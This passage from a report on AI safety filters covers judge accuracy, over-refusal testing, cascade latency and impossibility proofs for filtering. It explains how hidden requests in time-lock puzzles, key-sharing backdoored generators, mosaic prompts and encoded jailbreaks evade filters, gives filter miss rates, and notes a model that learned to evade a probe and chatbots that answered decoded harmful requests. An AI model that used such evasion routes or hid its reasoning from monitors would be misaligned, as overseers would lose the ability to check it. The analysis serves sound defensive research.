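The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful, a single one is weak evidence. Ten would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time if the judge's errors were independent, but errors on the same request are probably related, so the real figure would be lower. The researchers also selected the 41 requests that judges handled most consistently, which raised average accuracy to 70%. A benchmark limited to those requests would leave out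 the harms that are hardest to recognise, and its judges would still be wrong 30% of the time.

### Testing for over-refusal

In its November paper, Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as performance on harmful prompts, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. The company also argues that a refusal can be the wrong answer. Someone who mentions suicide may need support and directions to human help, and a model that refuses to discuss the subject would score well on a refusal test but fail that person. For sensitive subjects, the company writes, "An appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

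Some false positives are also more serious than others. Blocking the medication assistant's warning about a swollen face is worse than blocking its advice on storing tablets, but each counts as one false positive.

Evaluators commonly look for over-refusal in two ways. Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to show where a filter is overcautious. Samples of ordinary traffic show how often users will encounter wrongly blocked answers, but neither method can replace the other. Suppose 1% of exchanges concern changes to medication, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of those and nothing else. Its false-positive rate on all traffic is only 0.05%, even though one in 20 exchanges about medication changes is blocked.

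The generator refuses some requests even without a filter, so the developer needs to run the same traffic with and without the filter to find the refusals it adds. Business Standard reports that Anthropic makes a related distinction between tests that observe how a system behaves and tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour.

### Measuring the computing cost

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, warn that heavy layering of checks can add delays. In a cascade, the average delay is

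t₁ + q t₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are the times taken by the two stages and q is the share of exchanges that reaches the second. If the first stage takes 10 milliseconds, the second takes 500, and 5.5% of exchanges reach it, the average is 37.5 milliseconds. However, one exchange in 18 takes 510 milliseconds, so the developer should report the slowest cases as well as the average.

The mix of test prompts affects the measured delay as much as it affects accuracy. If half the prompts in a test were attacks and the first stage passed them all on, the average delay would be at least 260 milliseconds, about seven times the figure for ordinary traffic.

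## What proofs say a fast filter cannot catch

A filter that adds little delay has to do much less computing than the generator it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some generators, there are harmful prompts that a sufficiently fast filter can't tell apart from ordinary ones, however it is trained.

### A meaning that takes time to recover

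In the proofs, the generator is powerful but untrusted. The filter's designers can send the generator prompts and study its answers, but the filter can't read the generator's parameters or activations. The filter sees each prompt first and runs much faster than the generator. It must accept nearly all ordinary prompts, so it can't just block everything.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can make one quickly, but opening it takes a chosen number of computing steps, t. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The theorem assumes that the original puzzle is secure, which nobody has proved, although the puzzle has stood up to decades of use.

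Ball and colleagues consider an attacker who hides a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt, and a generator altered to recover such requests. The generator has time to recover the request, but the filter must decide before it could do the same. Without recovering the request, it is almost impossible to distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, so a filter that blocked the attacker's prompts would have to block ordinary prompts about as often.

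The theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. If ε were 0.5 and the generator needed 10¹² steps, the filter would have to run in well under a million steps. Once the puzzles were hard enough, the theorem wouldn't cover a filter that always took a tenth as long as the generator. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the generator's, which is more than this theorem shows.

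### Keys, answers and edits

Other theorems in the same work apply to filters with more computing power but rely on different assumptions. In the table, "polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, the usual definition of feasible computation.

| What the filter does | Computing power allowed | Main assumption | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Much less than the generator's | Time-lock puzzles | None |
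| Blocks prompts | Any polynomial time | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Attacker and generator share one |
| Blocks prompts | Any polynomial time | Public-key encryption | Only the generator has one |
| Blocks answers | Can exceed the generator's | Time-lock puzzles | None |
| Edits prompts | Any polynomial time | A watermark that survives the edits | Attacker and generator share one |

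The versions with keys defeat even a filter more powerful than the generator, because the filter lacks the key. They work only if the generator cooperates with attackers, as it might if somebody had tampered with its training.

A filter on answers has more information than a filter on prompts, because it receives both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem concerns harm that is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. They prove that for any generator whose answers are varied enough, there is an altered generator and an altered measure of harm such that the altered measure counts the altered generator's answers as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original generator's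 answers.

The proof relies on a specially chosen measure of harm, one that opens a lock hidden in the answer. The pharmacist's rule about stopping treatment doesn't involve opening a lock, so the theorem doesn't show that a filter must fail to enforce it. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They describe the construction as a covert channel between the generator and the measure of harm, which contradicts their completeness requirement that a system behave acceptably with at least a stated probability when nobody is attacking it. But a developer can't assume that an untrusted generator meets this requirement, so the objection narrows the theorem's scope without refuting it.

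A filter could rewrite a prompt to remove anything harmful instead of blocking it. The theorem for this case uses watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a text that someone with the right key can detect. If a watermark survives every edit the filter may make, a malicious generator can treat it as a signal to misbehave. No known watermark survives all edits, so a filter that rewrites prompts freely enough might still destroy the signal.

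### Harmful wholes made from permitted parts

Some violations escape a filter no matter how much computing power it has. Suppose a drug's limit is 40 mg a day, and a patient asks about the morning, noon and bedtime doses in three separate conversations. The assistant recommends 20 mg each time. Each answer is within the limit but the total is 60 mg, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time can't detect the violation.

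Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call the deliberate version of this a mosaic prompt. The user requests pieces that are each harmless alone, such as the separate functions of a malicious program, and combines them elsewhere. In the split requests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the generator instead combines the pieces within one exchange, where a filter can see all of them.

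The user has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers. This limits how much the method can help, because someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the risk needs judging case by case. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring. A filter that read all of a user's conversations could catch the 60 mg total, but only if the conversations could be linked to the same person. It would also miss any parts the person got elsewhere.

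A filter that sees only the answer can't recognise a violation in code, as with "watering the plants", and any permitted answer stands for a forbidden one in some code. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if the generator can follow any reversible code, and the filter must block every answer the user might be able to decode into something forbidden, then the filter has to block every answer or none.

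This standard is much stricter than any developer would use, since it treats a possible code as a real one. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt, where the user may have explained the code. Ball and colleagues' main theorem does cover such a filter, and it doesn't require the attacker and generator to agree on a secret code.

For generators that write programs, Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to real computers, but they point to the difficulty of detecting viruses as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

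### A limit on queries

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, claim that if a filter can make only a fixed number of queries to the generator per prompt, such as drawing that many candidate answers, the rate of harmful outputs stays above some positive number even with safety training. They assume that safety training is support-preserving, meaning that it can make an output less likely but never impossible.

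The probability that a filter returns a violation can be extremely small. Suppose a filter recognises every violation but must return one of q candidates. It fails only when all q are violations, which happens with probability pᑫ if each is independently a violation with probability p. With p at 10%, this is 1 in 10,000 for four candidates and 1 in 10¹⁶ for sixteen. If the filter may also refuse, it never has to return a violation. The paper's general definition of a filter doesn't forbid refusing, so the claim needs an extra condition to be true.

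The supporting theorems, for which the paper gives only proof sketches, don't fill this gap. In one, if one-way functions exist, the results of any efficient filter must differ from those of an ideal filter by at least a fixed amount. But wrongly blocking acceptable answers also counts as a difference, so this doesn't show that violations get through. Another gives a minimum rate of harm for filters that learn about the generator only through statistical averages. This minimum is proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the rule and m is the number of queries, so ten times as many queries reduce it to a tenth.

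Dutt and colleagues also tested filters on adversarial prompts. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful when a filter chose the candidate with the lowest keyword-based risk score.

| Generator | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

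They interpret these figures as a plateau above zero, although the rates were still falling at 64 queries. Keyword rules also supplied the harm labels, which no person checked. The remaining harm could therefore come from weak filters or wrong labels, so the experiment is poor evidence of a limit that better filters would also face.

### How far the theorems reach

None of these theorems estimates how often a filter will fail in ordinary use. In Ball and colleagues' main theorem, the altered generator treats almost all ordinary prompts exactly as the original did, so tests on ordinary prompts would be very unlikely to reveal the alteration.

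The theorem shows only that some vulnerable generators exist, not that any particular commercial model is one of them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, saying that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. It would be more accurate to say that no fast external filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible generator.

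Ball and colleagues accept that their generator is contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses have often led to real attacks in cryptography. They cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed theoretical.

Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them in plain text and 66% to 88% when the researchers disguised them with simple codes. ShieldGemma missed 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% in disguise. The filters were weak, but these results don't demonstrate the theorem's limit, because a filter could probably learn to recognise such simple codes. A disguised prompt that gets past the filter does harm only if the generator decodes and answers it.

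### More computing power

Making the filter as powerful as the generator removes the difference in speed, so the main time-lock theorem no longer applies. But a filter without the secret key would still fail against a generator that has it. Running such a powerful filter on every exchange could also roughly double the computing needed.

A cascade would avoid much of that computation but bring back the problem. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, a small filter passed about 10% of traffic to a large one. If the small filter can't distinguish a locked prompt from ordinary traffic, the prompt will reach the large filter only about 10% of the time, however capable the large one is.

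The developer must also make sure the powerful filter is trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose guarding AI agents with a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system if the guard were just as capable. One possible answer is that the guard can only judge proposals, while the agent can also carry them out.

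Villa and colleagues prove that a secure generator and a secure filter combine into a secure system, which supports building the two separately. However, the theorem assumes a secure filter and doesn't show how to build one. They also accept that the filter may need to be about as complex as the generator.

### Access to the generator's activations

A generator has to unlock a locked request before it can act on it, so its activations may then contain the recovered meaning. A filter that reads those activations might find the meaning without repeating the work. A probe can read the activations with very little computing power. This approach drops the assumption that the filter can't see inside the generator.

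The filter then works only if the generator represents the request in a form the probe can detect. Training can change that form, as it did when Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade a probe. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters need access to the generator's internals, but they don't prove that access is enough. Glukhov and colleagues leave such filters out of their proofs and expect reliable guarantees to be hard to establish. Dutt and colleagues' "white-box" filter doesn't test the idea, because it uses keywords, answer length and a rough measure of confidence instead of activations.

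An outside auditor would also depend on the developer for access. Ball and colleagues argue that governments should therefore be able to examine the parameters of the models they regulate.

### Letting the generator judge itself

A generator that judges its own answers has already worked out whatever meaning it is acting on. The same system both understands the request and judges it, so the judge has as much computing power as the generator. Ball and colleagues favour combining the two roles, arguing that intelligence can't be separated from judgement.

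If a generator judges its own answers, safety depends on its judgement. The malicious generators in the proofs could approve their own harmful answers. An honest generator could make the same mistake when judging an answer as it made when writing it.

A model that understands a harmful request may still answer it. Fairoze and colleagues (2025) found that several commercial chatbots decoded disguised requests and then gave harmful answers. Ball and colleagues attribute the harmful answers to a failure of the models' own safety training, whereas Quanta Magazine attributes them to filters that were too weak to decode the requests. If Ball and colleagues are right, a more powerful filter would not have fixed the models' failure to refuse requests they had decoded.
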